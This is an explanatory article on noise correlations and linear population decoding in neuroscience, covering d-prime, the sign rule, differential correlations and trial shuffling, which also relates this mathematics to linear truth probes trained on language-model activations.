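# Noise correlations and population decoding: what neuroscience found, and what it implies for reading truth from language model activations

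## What are noise correlations, and what does it mean to decode a population?

Noise correlations are correlations between the fluctuations of different neurons while the stimulus stays the same. For example, when a monkey sees the same moving pattern twice, a neuron in its visual cortex might fire nine times the first time and six the second, and a neighbouring neuron's firing tends to rise and fall with it. Population decoding means using the activity of many neurons to work out what the animal saw, heard or was about to do. Noise correlations matter for decoding because averaging over many neurons removes the fluctuations that are independent in each neuron but can leave those that neurons share. For about thirty years, neuroscientists have asked when shared fluctuations limit what a decoder can extract, and when they are harmless or even useful.

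People who study large language models face a similar problem. They train simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, for example to tell true sentences from false ones, and the classifiers' accuracy depends on how much that activity varies among sentences of the same kind.

### From one neuron to two

Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and a neuron's response is usually measured by counting its spikes in a fixed window of time. This count varies even when the stimulus is the same. Schneidman, in *Noise, Correlations, and Information in Neural Population Codes*, describes a fly that repeatedly watched the same pattern of bars drift past at constant speed while experimenters recorded a motion-sensitive neuron called H1. Fifty one-second stretches of the recording show highly irregular firing. This variability has many causes: ion channels open and close at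 random, synapses transmit unreliably, eyes make small movements, and networks of neurons can behave chaotically even without true randomness.

Because the causes are mixed, *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2020) defines noise by how it is measured. A response is noisy if it varies between trials with an identical stimulus. A trial is one presentation of the stimulus and the response to it. Some of this noise may be orderly activity related to something other than the stimulus.

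A neuron's tuning curve shows its mean response to each stimulus, averaged over many trials. In *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006) describe the standard picture of a neuron's response as its tuning curve plus noise. Two neurons can be correlated in their tuning curves and, separately, in their noise. The table gives made-up spike counts for two neurons and three directions of motion, with neuron 1's count before the comma and neuron 2's after it.

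| Direction | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8 | 6, 5 | 8, 6 | 10, 7 | 7, 4 | 8, 6 |
| B | 11, 6 | 14, 9 | 13, 10 | 12, 8 | 10, 7 | 12, 8 |
| C | 10, 10 | 8, 9 | 11, 12 | 9, 8 | 12, 11 | 10, 10 |

Signal correlation is the correlation between the two neurons' average responses across stimuli. For the three stimuli here, neuron 1 averages 8, 12 and 10 spikes, and neuron 2 averages 6, 8 and 10. The correlation between those two lists is 0.5, so the neurons have somewhat similar tuning.

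Noise correlation is measured within a row, across repeated trials of the same direction. On the first trial with direction A, neuron 1 fires one spike more than its average for A and neuron 2 fires two more than its own. On the second trial both fall below average. Across the five trials the correlation between these deviations is 0.8, and it is the same in the other two rows. Real values are much lower. The method is nearly the same with many stimuli. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* used 72 kinds of drifting grating. It subtracted each neuron's average spike count for a grating from its count on every trial of that grating, joined the remainders from all the gratings into one series per neuron, and correlated these series between neurons.

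Signal and noise correlations can differ in sign as well as size, since neurons with similar tuning may fluctuate in opposite directions. An experimenter can compute a signal correlation from neurons recorded on different days, but a noise correlation requires recording both neurons on the same trials.

### The population as a cloud of points

With more than two neurons, a geometrical description is easier to handle than a list of neuron pairs. In a space with one axis per neuron, the population's response on one trial is a single point, or equivalently a vector r whose entries are the spike counts. Repeated trials with one stimulus give a cloud of points around a centre, and another stimulus gives another cloud.

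For most of what follows, two quantities are enough to describe a pair of clouds. The mean difference δ is the vector from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. For directions A and B in the table, it is (12 − 8, 8 − 6) = (4, 2). The noise covariance Σ is a matrix with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair off the diagonal. For every direction in the table, each neuron has a variance of 2.5 and the two neurons have a covariance of 2.0.

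Σ also determines the shape of the cloud. Its eigenvectors are the cloud's axes, perpendicular directions along which the fluctuations are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. Each of these directions, together with its variance, is called a noise mode. The two neurons in the table have one mode in which they rise and fall together, with variance 4.5, and another in which one rises as the other falls, with variance 0.5. The first mode has nine times the variance of the second, so the cloud is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal.

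### The best weighted sum

A linear readout multiplies each neuron's response by a weight and adds up the results. The output is written wᵀr, short for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ and so on through the population. To decide between two stimuli, the decoder compares this sum with a threshold. Geometrically, it draws a line between the clouds (a plane, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, for larger populations) and chooses a stimulus by which side the point falls on.

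How good is a given set of weights? When the stimulus changes from A to B, the average output moves by wᵀδ. While the stimulus stays fixed, the output fluctuates with variance wᵀΣw. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves this ratio as it was, so nothing is lost by fixing wᵀδ = 1 and looking for the weights with the smallest variance. Setting the derivative of wᵀΣw − 2λ(wᵀδ − 1) to zero, with λ a multiplier that enforces the constraint, gives Σw = λδ. Hence

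w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Putting these weights back into the ratio gives its largest possible value, the squared d′ (d-prime) of the best linear readout:

d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

d′ is the distance between the mean outputs for the two conditions, measured in standard deviations of the output. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) derives the same weights in the same way and notes that the derivation doesn't require Gaussian noise. If the two conditions have different covariances, the average of the two covariance matrices replaces Σ.

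For directions A and B, the best weights are proportional to (2, −1). Neuron 2 gets a negative weight even though it fires more for B than for A, because it shares much of neuron 1's noise and subtracting its response cancels more noise than signal. The resulting d′² is 8. A readout that uses δ itself as its weights, and so ignores the covariance, reaches only 4.9. Neuron 1 alone would give 6.4, so in this example adding a second informative neuron with δ as the weights makes the readout less accurate.

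The squared d′ of 8 is a sum over the noise modes, where each mode contributes the squared component of δ along it divided by the mode's variance. Here the noisy mode contributes 18/4.5 = 4 and the quiet mode contributes 2/0.5 = 4. The quiet mode supplies half of the total even though only a tenth of the squared length of δ lies along it. An optimal readout relies heavily on small differences in quiet directions, which gives it its advantage but also causes much of its trouble when data are scarce.

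### From two stimuli to a continuous one

Many experiments concern a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the angle θ of a moving pattern. Two angles far apart are easier to tell apart than two close together, so a measure of the population's precision has to allow for the distance between them. Dividing d′² by the squared difference in angle does that. As the difference shrinks, δ divided by the difference in angle approaches f′, the change in mean response per unit of stimulus (the slopes of all the tuning curves, collected in a vector), and the result is the linear Fisher information:

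I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′.

If a linear decoder estimates the angle without bias, the variance of its estimate is at least 1/I, and the weights Σ⁻¹f′, suitably scaled, reach that minimum. When I is 0.04 per squared degree, for example, the best such decoder has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. For two nearby stimuli, d′ is the difference between them multiplied by √I.

Linear Fisher information measures only the information that a single weighted sum can extract. Kanitscheider and colleagues note that neurons in the primary visual cortex encode information about faces, but extracting it takes elaborate nonlinear processing, so the linear Fisher information about faces in that area is low.

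The reason to prefer this quantity to the percentage of correct answers is that it can be added across populations. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, point out that when two populations share no noise, the information in the combined population is the sum of the information in each. Percent correct doesn't add this way. It levels off near 100 regardless of how the neurons behave, so a plot of accuracy against population size can make information seem to have stopped growing when it is still increasing linearly.

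The formulas assume that δ and Σ are known, but experimenters must estimate both from a limited number of trials. Putting the estimates directly into the formula overestimates the information, partly because squaring a noisy estimate of δ makes its errors look like signal. Training a decoder on some trials and testing it on others underestimates the information, because weights learned from few trials are not the best ones. In simulations with 50 neurons, Kanitscheider and colleagues found that a decoder tested this way needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to recover 90% of the true information. They derived a correction for the direct formula that works with far fewer trials, as long as there are more trials than neurons.

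### A puzzle in a monkey's visual cortex

Much of the interest in these questions comes from an experiment on area MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex in which most neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. In *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) trained three rhesus monkeys to watch a field of flickering dots for two seconds and report, with an eye movement, which of two opposite directions the dots were moving in. Only some of the dots moved together while the rest jumped about at random, and the task was harder when fewer dots moved together. The experimenters recorded one MT neuron during the task to compare the neuron with the monkey on the same trials.

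They scored the neuron with a method from signal detection theory. For a given criterion, say 40 spikes, they counted how often the response exceeded it for motion in the neuron's preferred direction and how often for motion in the opposite direction. Plotting one proportion against the other for every possible criterion traces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a random response to preferred motion is larger than a random response to opposite motion. An area of 0.5 is chance performance, and 1 is perfect discrimination. For one neuron in the study, the area was 0.51 when 0.8% of the dots moved together and 0.99 at 12.8%. If the noise is bell-shaped and equal in both conditions, d′ determines the AUROC, so the readouts of the invented neurons above, with squared d′ of 8 and 4.9, would score about 0.98 and 0.94.

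Britten and colleagues then compared thresholds, the percentage of dots that had to move together for 82% of answers to be correct. Across 216 neurons, the ratio of the neuron's threshold to the monkey's had a geometric mean of 1.19. For 109 of them, the neuron's performance was statistically indistinguishable from the monkey's. Some neurons clearly outperformed the monkey. One had a threshold of 4.7%, compared with the monkey's 13.0%.

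The design favoured the neurons because the experimenters matched the size, speed and direction of the display to each neuron they recorded. Earlier studies, most of which didn't do this, had typically found that only the best neurons came close to the animal's performance. Even so, the monkey should have outperformed its individual neurons by a wide margin. MT contains a great many neurons, and averaging 100 equally good ones with independent noise would cut the noise to a tenth.

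Britten and colleagues thought the decision could rest on either a small number of independent neurons or a much larger pool whose members fluctuated together. To test for shared fluctuation, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons at the same time. The average correlation of their spike counts was 0.12. Even a correlation this small limits how much a plain average of identical neurons improves with pool size. As the pool grows, the variance of the average falls towards the shared part, 12% of a single neuron's variance, but no lower. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) cite studies with correlations of 0.15 to 0.20, at which the average of an arbitrarily large pool is only two to three times as accurate as one neuron.

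This answer was persuasive, but it depends on treating the neurons as interchangeable. Real neurons differ in their tuning, and a decoder may weight them unequally. Averbeck and colleagues stress that correlations can then lower the information in a population, raise it or leave it unchanged. An average correlation of 0.12 is not enough to tell which of these effects the correlations have.

### The same calculation inside a language model

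A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a vector of several thousand numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Its values for a particular input are called activations, as are the values of the model's other internal units.

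A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label, often whether a statement is true. To train a truth probe, a researcher collects simple statements, half true and half false, runs each through the model and saves the residual stream at one layer, usually at the statement's final token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and a logistic regression probe, which learns a weight for every coordinate from 70% of the statements and is tested on the remaining 30%. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, uses a simpler method that takes the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones as the direction. This difference is δ, and a probe with δ as its weights is called a difference-of-means probe, or a "mass-mean" probe in much of the literature.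 *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a direction for correct answers that takes only fifty labelled examples to compute and a single weighted sum to apply.

These probes can work very well. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction on Qwen3-32B, using four sets of 354 statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, with half of the sets in negated form. It then applied that direction unchanged in 15 models to 200 statements not used in the fitting. The AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But when the threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 1% of the negative cases, the median share of positive cases caught was only half. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a probe misses many positive cases at the strict thresholds that keep false alarms rare.

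*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether a probe has merely picked up patterns of wording by training a classifier on the text alone. It compares this classifier with probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, which were trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about translations. The text-only classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 in two sizes of Llama 2. Wording patterns that such a classifier can detect therefore don't explain the probes' scores on this test.

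*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a model might come to have such a direction. In text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that separates the two can predict later words better. In the paper, a one-layer toy transformer first memorised individual facts, then learned more slowly to separate true from false statements linearly.

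A probe of this kind and a neural decoder are the same mathematical object. Both compute a weighted sum of a vector's entries and compare it with a threshold, and the derivation of the optimal weights Σ⁻¹δ doesn't depend on where the vectors came from. For activations from true and false statements, δ is the difference between the two class means, Σ is the within-class covariance, and d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the best squared separation that any linear probe can achieve. If the activations in each class are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression converges on these weights given enough data.

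The algebra does not specify what the spread within each cloud consists of. In the monkey it is variation between repeats of one stimulus, while in the model it is variation between different statements that share a label, and it is far from obvious that the latter should be called noise. The model case also differs in practice, because the probe in *Social Priors* used 1,416 statements, fewer than the vector has coordinates. A covariance matrix estimated from so few examples has no inverse, so anyone who wants the weights Σ⁻¹δ must first decide how to simplify Σ.

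## When do correlations help a readout, and when do they harm it?

The effect of a noise correlation depends on how the neurons' signals are related, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose both have noise variance σ² and their noise correlation is ρ. When the stimulus changes, each neuron's average count shifts up or down by a. The shift δ is (a, a) if both neurons fire more, and (a, −a) if the first fires more and the second less.

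The noise has two modes. In one, the neurons rise and fall together, with variance σ²(1 + ρ). In the other, one rises as the other falls, with variance σ²(1 − ρ). δ has a squared length of 2a² and lies entirely along one of these modes, so

d′² = 2a² / (σ²(1 + ρ)) when the neurons respond alike, and

d′² = 2a² / (σ²(1 − ρ)) when they respond oppositely.

With a = σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, squared d′ is 1.33 for the pair that responds alike and 4 for the pair that responds oppositely. Independent noise would give 2 in either case. If the noise is Gaussian, the best decoder is right on 72% of trials with the first pair and 84% with the second, compared with 76% for either pair when the noise is independent.

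When two neurons respond alike, the decoder adds their responses, so their shared noise adds up along with the signal. When they respond oppositely, the decoder subtracts one response from the other, which cancels the shared noise and keeps the signal.

### The sign rule

Noise correlations generally help a readout when their sign is opposite to that of the signal correlation and harm it when the signs match, a pattern neuroscientists call the sign rule. To derive the rule for weak correlations, we can measure each neuron's response in units of its own noise, so that Σ has ones on the diagonal and the noise correlations ρᵢⱼ everywhere else. Squared d′ is then approximately the sum of δᵢ² over all neurons minus the sum of 2ρᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs. A pair raises squared d′ if its noise correlation and the product of its two signals have opposite signs.

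Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014), in *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, proved that if noise and signal correlations have opposite signs in every pair of neurons, linear Fisher information is higher than with independent noise, whatever the strength of the correlations, the tuning curves or the number of neurons. The other half of the sign rule, that noise correlations reduce information when the signs match, is guaranteed only when those correlations are very weak. This is because information is a convex function of the noise correlations. If information rises as the correlations grow in proportion from zero, it keeps rising, but if it falls at first, it can later rise again, even above its value for independent noise.

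The invented neurons from the previous section, with δ = (4, 2) and a variance of 2.5 each, are an example of this. The table gives squared d′ for that pair and the two pairs above, again with a = σ = 1.

| Noise correlation | Respond alike, (1, 1) | Respond oppositely, (1, −1) | Respond alike but unequally, (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
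| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 19.7 |

In the last column, the worst correlation is 0.5, where the best decoder gives neuron 2 a weight of zero and the pair provides the same information as neuron 1 alone. Above 0.5, neuron 2 becomes useful again as a measure of neuron 1's noise, and at 0.8 the pair is as informative as it would be with independent noise. For two neurons of equal variance with signals a₁ and a₂ of the same sign, a positive correlation helps once it exceeds 2a₁a₂/(a₁² + a₂²). This threshold reaches 1 only when the two signals are equal, in which case no positive correlation helps.

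Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, reached the same conclusion in a general theory. They found that noise correlations always help if they are strong enough, unless the neurons' signal correlation is perfect. They wanted to explain why recordings from early sensory systems and cortex typically find many pairs whose signal and noise correlations are both large and positive, a combination that should harm coding according to the sign rule. But the threshold can be high. If one neuron's signal is 80% of the other's, the noise correlation must exceed 0.98 to help. At the average correlation of 0.12 that Zohary and colleagues measured in area MT, an isolated pair with signals of the same sign benefits only if one signal is less than about 6% of the other.

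The sign rule is also easy to misapply, because signal correlation in Hu and colleagues' theorem for Fisher information depends on the slopes of the two neurons' tuning curves at the stimulus being decoded, not on the overall similarity of the curves. Two neurons that prefer motion at 80 and 100 degrees have very similar tuning. But as the direction increases past 90 degrees, the first neuron's response falls and the second's rises, so a positive noise correlation helps a decoder tell 89 from 91 degrees. Near 60 degrees both responses rise, and a weak positive correlation does harm.

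### The same rule as an angle

Larger populations are easier to think about in terms of the angle between δ and the main noise mode, the direction in which the population fluctuates most. The largest fluctuations resemble a change of stimulus and are hard to remove when this angle is small, but the decoder can ignore them when it is close to 90 degrees. For two neurons with equal variances and a positive correlation ρ, the correlation neither helps nor harms at the angle φ where cos 2φ = ρ, and it does harm at smaller angles. This break-even angle is 42 degrees for a correlation of 0.1, 30 degrees for 0.5 and 18 degrees for 0.8. Stronger correlations therefore do harm over a narrower range of angles, although the harm within that range can be worse. With many neurons, the angle to the main mode is not enough to predict the effect, because δ can be perpendicular to that mode and still lie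 along the second-noisiest direction.

Mahuas and colleagues found an effect of this kind using neuronal recordings and models. For complex visual stimuli, noise correlations improved the encoding of fine detail but worsened the encoding of large-scale features, which the neurons already encoded well. This fits the geometry if a large bright patch drives many neighbouring neurons together, much as shared noise does, while fine detail drives them differently.

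Correlations between units with opposite preferences also seem to help in decoding human brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of brain called voxels. Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues (2017), in *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, used scans of 17 people who viewed blocks of faces and scenes. They labelled each voxel in part of the temporal lobe as preferring faces or scenes. They then measured how strongly each voxel's activity correlated with that of voxels preferring the other category, using separate scans in which people only looked at a fixed point. A classifier using the 1% of voxels with the highest correlations was more accurate than one using the 1% with the lowest, and accuracy rose steadily across the percentiles in between.

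The experimenters selected voxels and did not manipulate their correlations, so other differences between the voxels could also have affected decoding. In fact, voxels that strongly preferred one category tended to have high noise correlations with voxels preferring the other. Bejjanki and colleagues varied strength of preference and noise correlation separately in simulations and found that each could affect decoding.

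### Many neurons that respond alike

The case for correlations as a serious limit on the brain rests on a population of N neurons in which every neuron has the same signal a and variance σ², and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ. This population has one shared mode, in which all the neurons rise and fall together, with variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ). The other N − 1 modes each have variance σ²(1 − ρ). Since all the neurons have the same signal, δ lies entirely along the shared mode, and its squared length is Na². Hence

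d′² = Na² / (σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

As N grows, this levels off at a²/(σ²ρ). With a = σ and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 10. Nine neurons reach half of it, and 100 neurons reach 9.2, compared with 100 if the noise were independent. A 101st neuron adds less than 0.01. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke explain that each neuron shares part of its error with all the others, so the error in the total grows with the size of the population.

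Negative correlations would help these neurons, but they can only be weak in a large population. The variance of the shared mode can't be negative, so the correlation in a population of 100 can't be lower than about −0.01.

At the correlation of 0.12 that Zohary and colleagues measured, the limit is 8.3, and 100 neurons reach 93% of it. In *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) cited simulations in which the advantage of averaging levelled off at roughly 100 neurons, and wrote that "adding more neurons is futile". They therefore proposed that the basic signalling unit of the cortex is a pool of 50 to 100 neurons, about as many as fit in a column as wide as the dendrites (input branches) of one large cell.

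The proposal was part of a larger argument that the cortex carries information in noisy firing rates and makes those rates reliable by averaging over redundant neurons. The figure of 100 is about right for that kind of averaging, but not for every decoder.

### Neurons that respond differently

Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, began their reply with a sum that adds the first neuron's response, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. If every neuron has variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the shared noise cancels. Dividing the sum by the number of neurons, N, gives a variance of σ²(1 − ρ)/N, which goes to zero as the population grows, whereas the variance of the plain average levels off at ρσ².

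An alternating sum is useful only if some signal survives the subtraction. Let the signals aᵢ differ from neuron to neuron, with mean ā and variance v across the population. The part of δ that is common to all the neurons lies along the shared mode, and everything else is perpendicular to it. Adding up the contributions of the modes gives

d′² = Nā² / (σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)) + Nv / (σ²(1 − ρ)).

The first term is the one from the previous calculation, which levels off. The second grows in proportion to N. In the next table, ρ is 0.1, and σ and the mean signal are both 1. In the last column, the signals have a standard deviation of 0.3 across neurons.

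| Neurons | Identical signals, independent noise | Identical signals, correlated noise | Varied signals, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 19.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 1,010 |

So modest variety in the signals is enough to remove the ceiling. Abbott and Dayan derived this result for Fisher information, with the slopes of the tuning curves in place of aᵢ. In their uniform model, information stops growing only if all the tuning curves are identical except for a constant added to each. They pointed out that real neurons almost always vary in their preferences.

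The correlations still reduce information after the ceiling is removed. With the same varied signals and independent noise, 1,000 neurons would have a squared d′ of 1,090, about ten times the value in the table. Abbott and Dayan asked separately whether information keeps growing with N and whether correlations reduce it. In a large population of this kind, a uniform positive correlation raises information above the independent value only if ρ exceeds the squared mean signal divided by the mean squared signal. When half the signals are positive and half are negative, with a mean near zero, almost any positive correlation is enough. In the table's example, ρ would have to exceed 0.92.

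A uniform correlation is also unrealistic, since neurons with similar tuning tend to share more noise. Abbott and Dayan modelled this by arranging neurons in order of their preferred stimulus and giving neurons i and j a correlation of ρ raised to the power |i − j|. In this model, stronger correlations reduce the information in a large population. At ρ = 0.5, the information is a third of what independent neurons would provide, but it still grows in proportion to N.

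That growth depends on how the correlations change as the population gets larger. Adding neurons over the same range of preferences makes neighbours' tuning more similar. If the noise correlation depends on the difference in preference, the correlation between neighbours must then approach 1 as N increases. Abbott and Dayan noted that information can level off in this case.

Suppose a population's neurons have tuning curves with the same bell shape and preferred directions spaced evenly around a circle. When the stimulus turns slightly, neurons on one side of it fire more and those on the other side fire less, so δ varies smoothly around the circle. If noise correlations fall off smoothly as preferred directions get further apart, the strongest noise modes are also smooth patterns. Adding neurons then increases signal and noise in these patterns at the same rate, so linear Fisher information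 levels off.

Real tuning curves differ in width, and some neurons fire far more than others at their preferred direction. Variation in height alone gives δ a jagged component, because neighbouring neurons no longer change by similar amounts. Smoothly shared noise has little variance in jagged patterns, so the information in that component keeps growing with the number of neurons.

Strengthening the correlations in such a varied population adds noise to the smooth patterns and removes it from the jagged ones. In small populations the added noise can matter more, in which case weaker correlations are better. But in model populations of more than a few hundred neurons with varied tuning, the reduction in noise can outweigh the increase, and stronger correlations can raise the information substantially. A fall in noise correlations when an animal pays attention or learns a task is therefore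 not enough to show that its neurons have become more informative.

This comparison changes the correlations while keeping each neuron's variance fixed, which reduces the total amount of noise. For two neurons with a correlation of 0.8, the ellipse that describes the noise has 60% of the area it would have at zero correlation. Raising both variances to restore the original area would lower the squared d′ of the (4, 2) pair from 8 to 4.8. In the large varied populations, too, much of the apparent benefit of stronger correlations comes from this reduction in total noise.

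In the extreme case, correlations leave some direction with no noise at all. Hu and colleagues proved that the best correlations always lie at the edge of what is mathematically allowed. They also found that, for large populations with randomly chosen tuning, there are very probably noise structures that would let a decoder perform as if there were no noise. Many of these structures strongly violate the sign rule. But they work only if the noise cancels exactly, and real neurons also have private noise, for instance from unreliable synapses, which no other neuron's activity can cancel.

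Whether correlations help also depends on the decoder. Fisher information allows a different set of weights for each small range of stimuli. A decoder that must estimate every direction on the circle with one fixed set of weights can't exploit the jagged differences in the same way, and it may do better when correlations are weaker. Abbott and Dayan acknowledged that they had not considered how hard it would be for the brain to implement an optimal decoder, and that correlations could make it harder.

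### Correlations that change with the stimulus

So far the stimulus has changed only the average responses. It can also change the correlations, which then carry information about the stimulus. Suppose two neurons have the same averages and variances for stimuli A and B, but their noise correlation is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Then δ is zero, so every weighted sum of the responses has the same average for both stimuli, and the squared d′ of every linear readout is zero. If the noise is bell-shaped, the AUROC of every weighted sum is 0.5.

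A decoder that multiplies the two neurons' deviations from average does better. If both neurons are above average or both are below, the product is positive and the decoder chooses A. Otherwise it chooses B. For bell-shaped noise this is the best possible rule, and it is right two thirds of the time.

For Gaussian noise, the full Fisher information contains a second term for this kind of signal:

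I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′ + ½ Tr(Σ′Σ⁻¹Σ′Σ⁻¹),

where Σ′ is the change in the noise covariance per unit of stimulus, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term is the linear Fisher information. The second is zero if the covariance stays the same. Abbott and Dayan calculated it for noise whose size is proportional to each neuron's average response, and found that part of the information doesn't depend on the overall noise level. A noisier population of this type still reveals the stimulus through how much its responses vary.

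Shamir and Sompolinsky (2001), in *Correlation Codes in Neuronal Populations*, studied populations in which long-range correlations greatly suppress the information in the average responses. The Fisher information in the variances and covariances still grew linearly with the number of neurons. They proposed extracting it with a bilinear readout, which weights products of responses.

Despite the paper's title, most of this information came from changes in the variances of single neurons. This makes the information easier to read out, because a decoder can square each neuron's deviation without considering pairs. A readout that uses every product needs far more weights. For 1,000 neurons, there are 500,500 distinct products, including squares, compared with 1,000 responses.

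### Shuffling the trials

Experimenters can't switch off noise correlations in a living brain without changing anything else, so they remove them from the recorded data by trial shuffling. They take all the trials with one stimulus and reorder them separately for each neuron, so a shuffled "trial" might combine neuron 1's response from trial 3 with neuron 2's response from trial 5. Each neuron keeps its average and variance for each stimulus, but the noise correlations disappear, apart from any that arise by chance. Compared with independence, correlations help if a decoder trained and tested on the real data extracts more information than one trained and tested on the shuffled data, and harm if it extracts less.

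Researchers usually repeat the shuffle many times, because any single shuffle leaves some correlation by chance. *MINT* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2025), a software toolbox for analysing neural information, uses these repeats to estimate the range of values expected without correlations. It also corrects for the bias from limited data, which can be as large as the true value.

A decoder can need to account for correlations even when shuffling them away makes no difference to the information available. The (4, 2) pair has a squared d′ of 8 both with its real correlation of 0.8 and with none, so an ideal shuffling experiment would find no effect. But a decoder trained on the shuffled data would use weights proportional to (4, 2), and on the real data those weights give a squared d′ of only 4.9. To test whether a decoder needs to account for correlations, an experimenter has to train it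 on shuffled trials and test it on real ones.

Shuffling also doesn't show what a smaller change in the correlations would do, because it only compares the real correlations with zero. Halving the correlation of the same pair to 0.4 would lower its squared d′ to 6.5, even though removing the correlation completely would leave it at 8. The shuffled population is a useful benchmark, but Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke add that a population with independent noise and the same single-neuron responses may be impossible to build, since the connections that give neurons their tuning also give them shared noise.

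Shuffling also removes every kind of noise correlation at once. If correlations that resemble the signal remove as much information as stimulus-dependent correlations add, the net effect is zero and the comparison reveals neither. The information breakdown, an alternative included in Lorenz and colleagues' toolbox, separates the contributions of different kinds of correlation. They recommend calculating it directly from response probabilities only for two or three neurons. With more neurons, the number of possible joint responses exceeds any realistic number of trials, so researchers must first reduce the population's activity to fewer dimensions.

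Results from such small groups are a poor guide to large populations. For two identical neurons with a correlation of 0.1, shuffling raises squared d′ from 1.82 to 2, a 10% gain that could easily be missed in a short experiment. For 1,000 such neurons, shuffling would raise squared d′ from 9.9 to 1,000.

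## Which correlations put a ceiling on information?

The identical neurons in the previous section hit a ceiling because their shared noise looks just like a change of stimulus. This is no longer true once the neurons' signals differ from one another. Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014) generalized this in *Information-limiting correlations*, arguing that only one pattern of noise correlation limits the information in a large population. In that pattern, each pair's covariance is proportional to the product of the slopes of the two neurons' tuning curves. They called these differential correlations because slopes are derivatives.

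### Noise that looks like a change of stimulus

Suppose a pattern moves at angle θ, but on each trial the population responds as if the angle were θ + η, where η is a small random error with mean zero and variance ε. The error shifts the average response by ηf′, where f′ is the vector of slopes. Across trials, these shifts add ε f′f′ᵀ to the noise covariance. If Σ₀ is the covariance of all the other noise, then

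Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ.

To find the linear Fisher information, we need the inverse of Σ. The Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard result for the inverse of a matrix plus the product of a vector with itself, gives

Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ − ε Σ₀⁻¹f′f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹ / (1 + ε f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′).

Now multiply by f′ᵀ on the left and f′ on the right. Every f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′ becomes I₀, the information that the population would have without the extra noise, so

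I = I₀ − εI₀² / (1 + εI₀) = I₀ / (1 + εI₀).

If I₀ grows without limit as neurons are added, I approaches 1/ε and never exceeds it. Kafashan and colleagues write the same result as 1/I = 1/I₀ + 1/I∞, where I∞ is the ceiling. Since 1/I is the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate, the equation splits that variance into two parts. The 1/I₀ part comes from the other noise and shrinks as the population grows, while the 1/I∞ part equals ε and stays the same.

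For the identical neurons, which all have the same signal a, a uniform correlation ρ is a differential correlation with ε = σ²ρ/a². The ceiling found earlier is 1/ε.

No decoder can remove this noise, because nothing in the population's activity distinguishes it from a real change. A pattern at 45 degrees with an error of 0.1 degrees produces the same average response as a pattern at 45.1 degrees with no error, and the remaining noise has the same distribution. A decoder that read the population perfectly would recover θ + η and still be wrong by η. Averaging across neurons doesn't help, since every neuron's response reflects the same η. Only evidence from outside the response would help, such as a second look at the pattern with a new error.

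For larger errors, the noise has to follow the curve that the average response f(θ) traces through the space of possible responses as the angle changes. The derivative f′ gives the direction of that curve at only one point. Large fluctuations along a straight line in that direction would leave the curve, and a nonlinear decoder might then recognise them as noise.

### A very small correlation

Suppose each neuron contributes 0.1 units of information per squared degree, and ε is 0.01 squared degrees. The shared error then has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the ceiling is 100 units per squared degree.

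| Neurons | Information without the shared error | Information with it | Standard deviation of the best estimate, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.332° |
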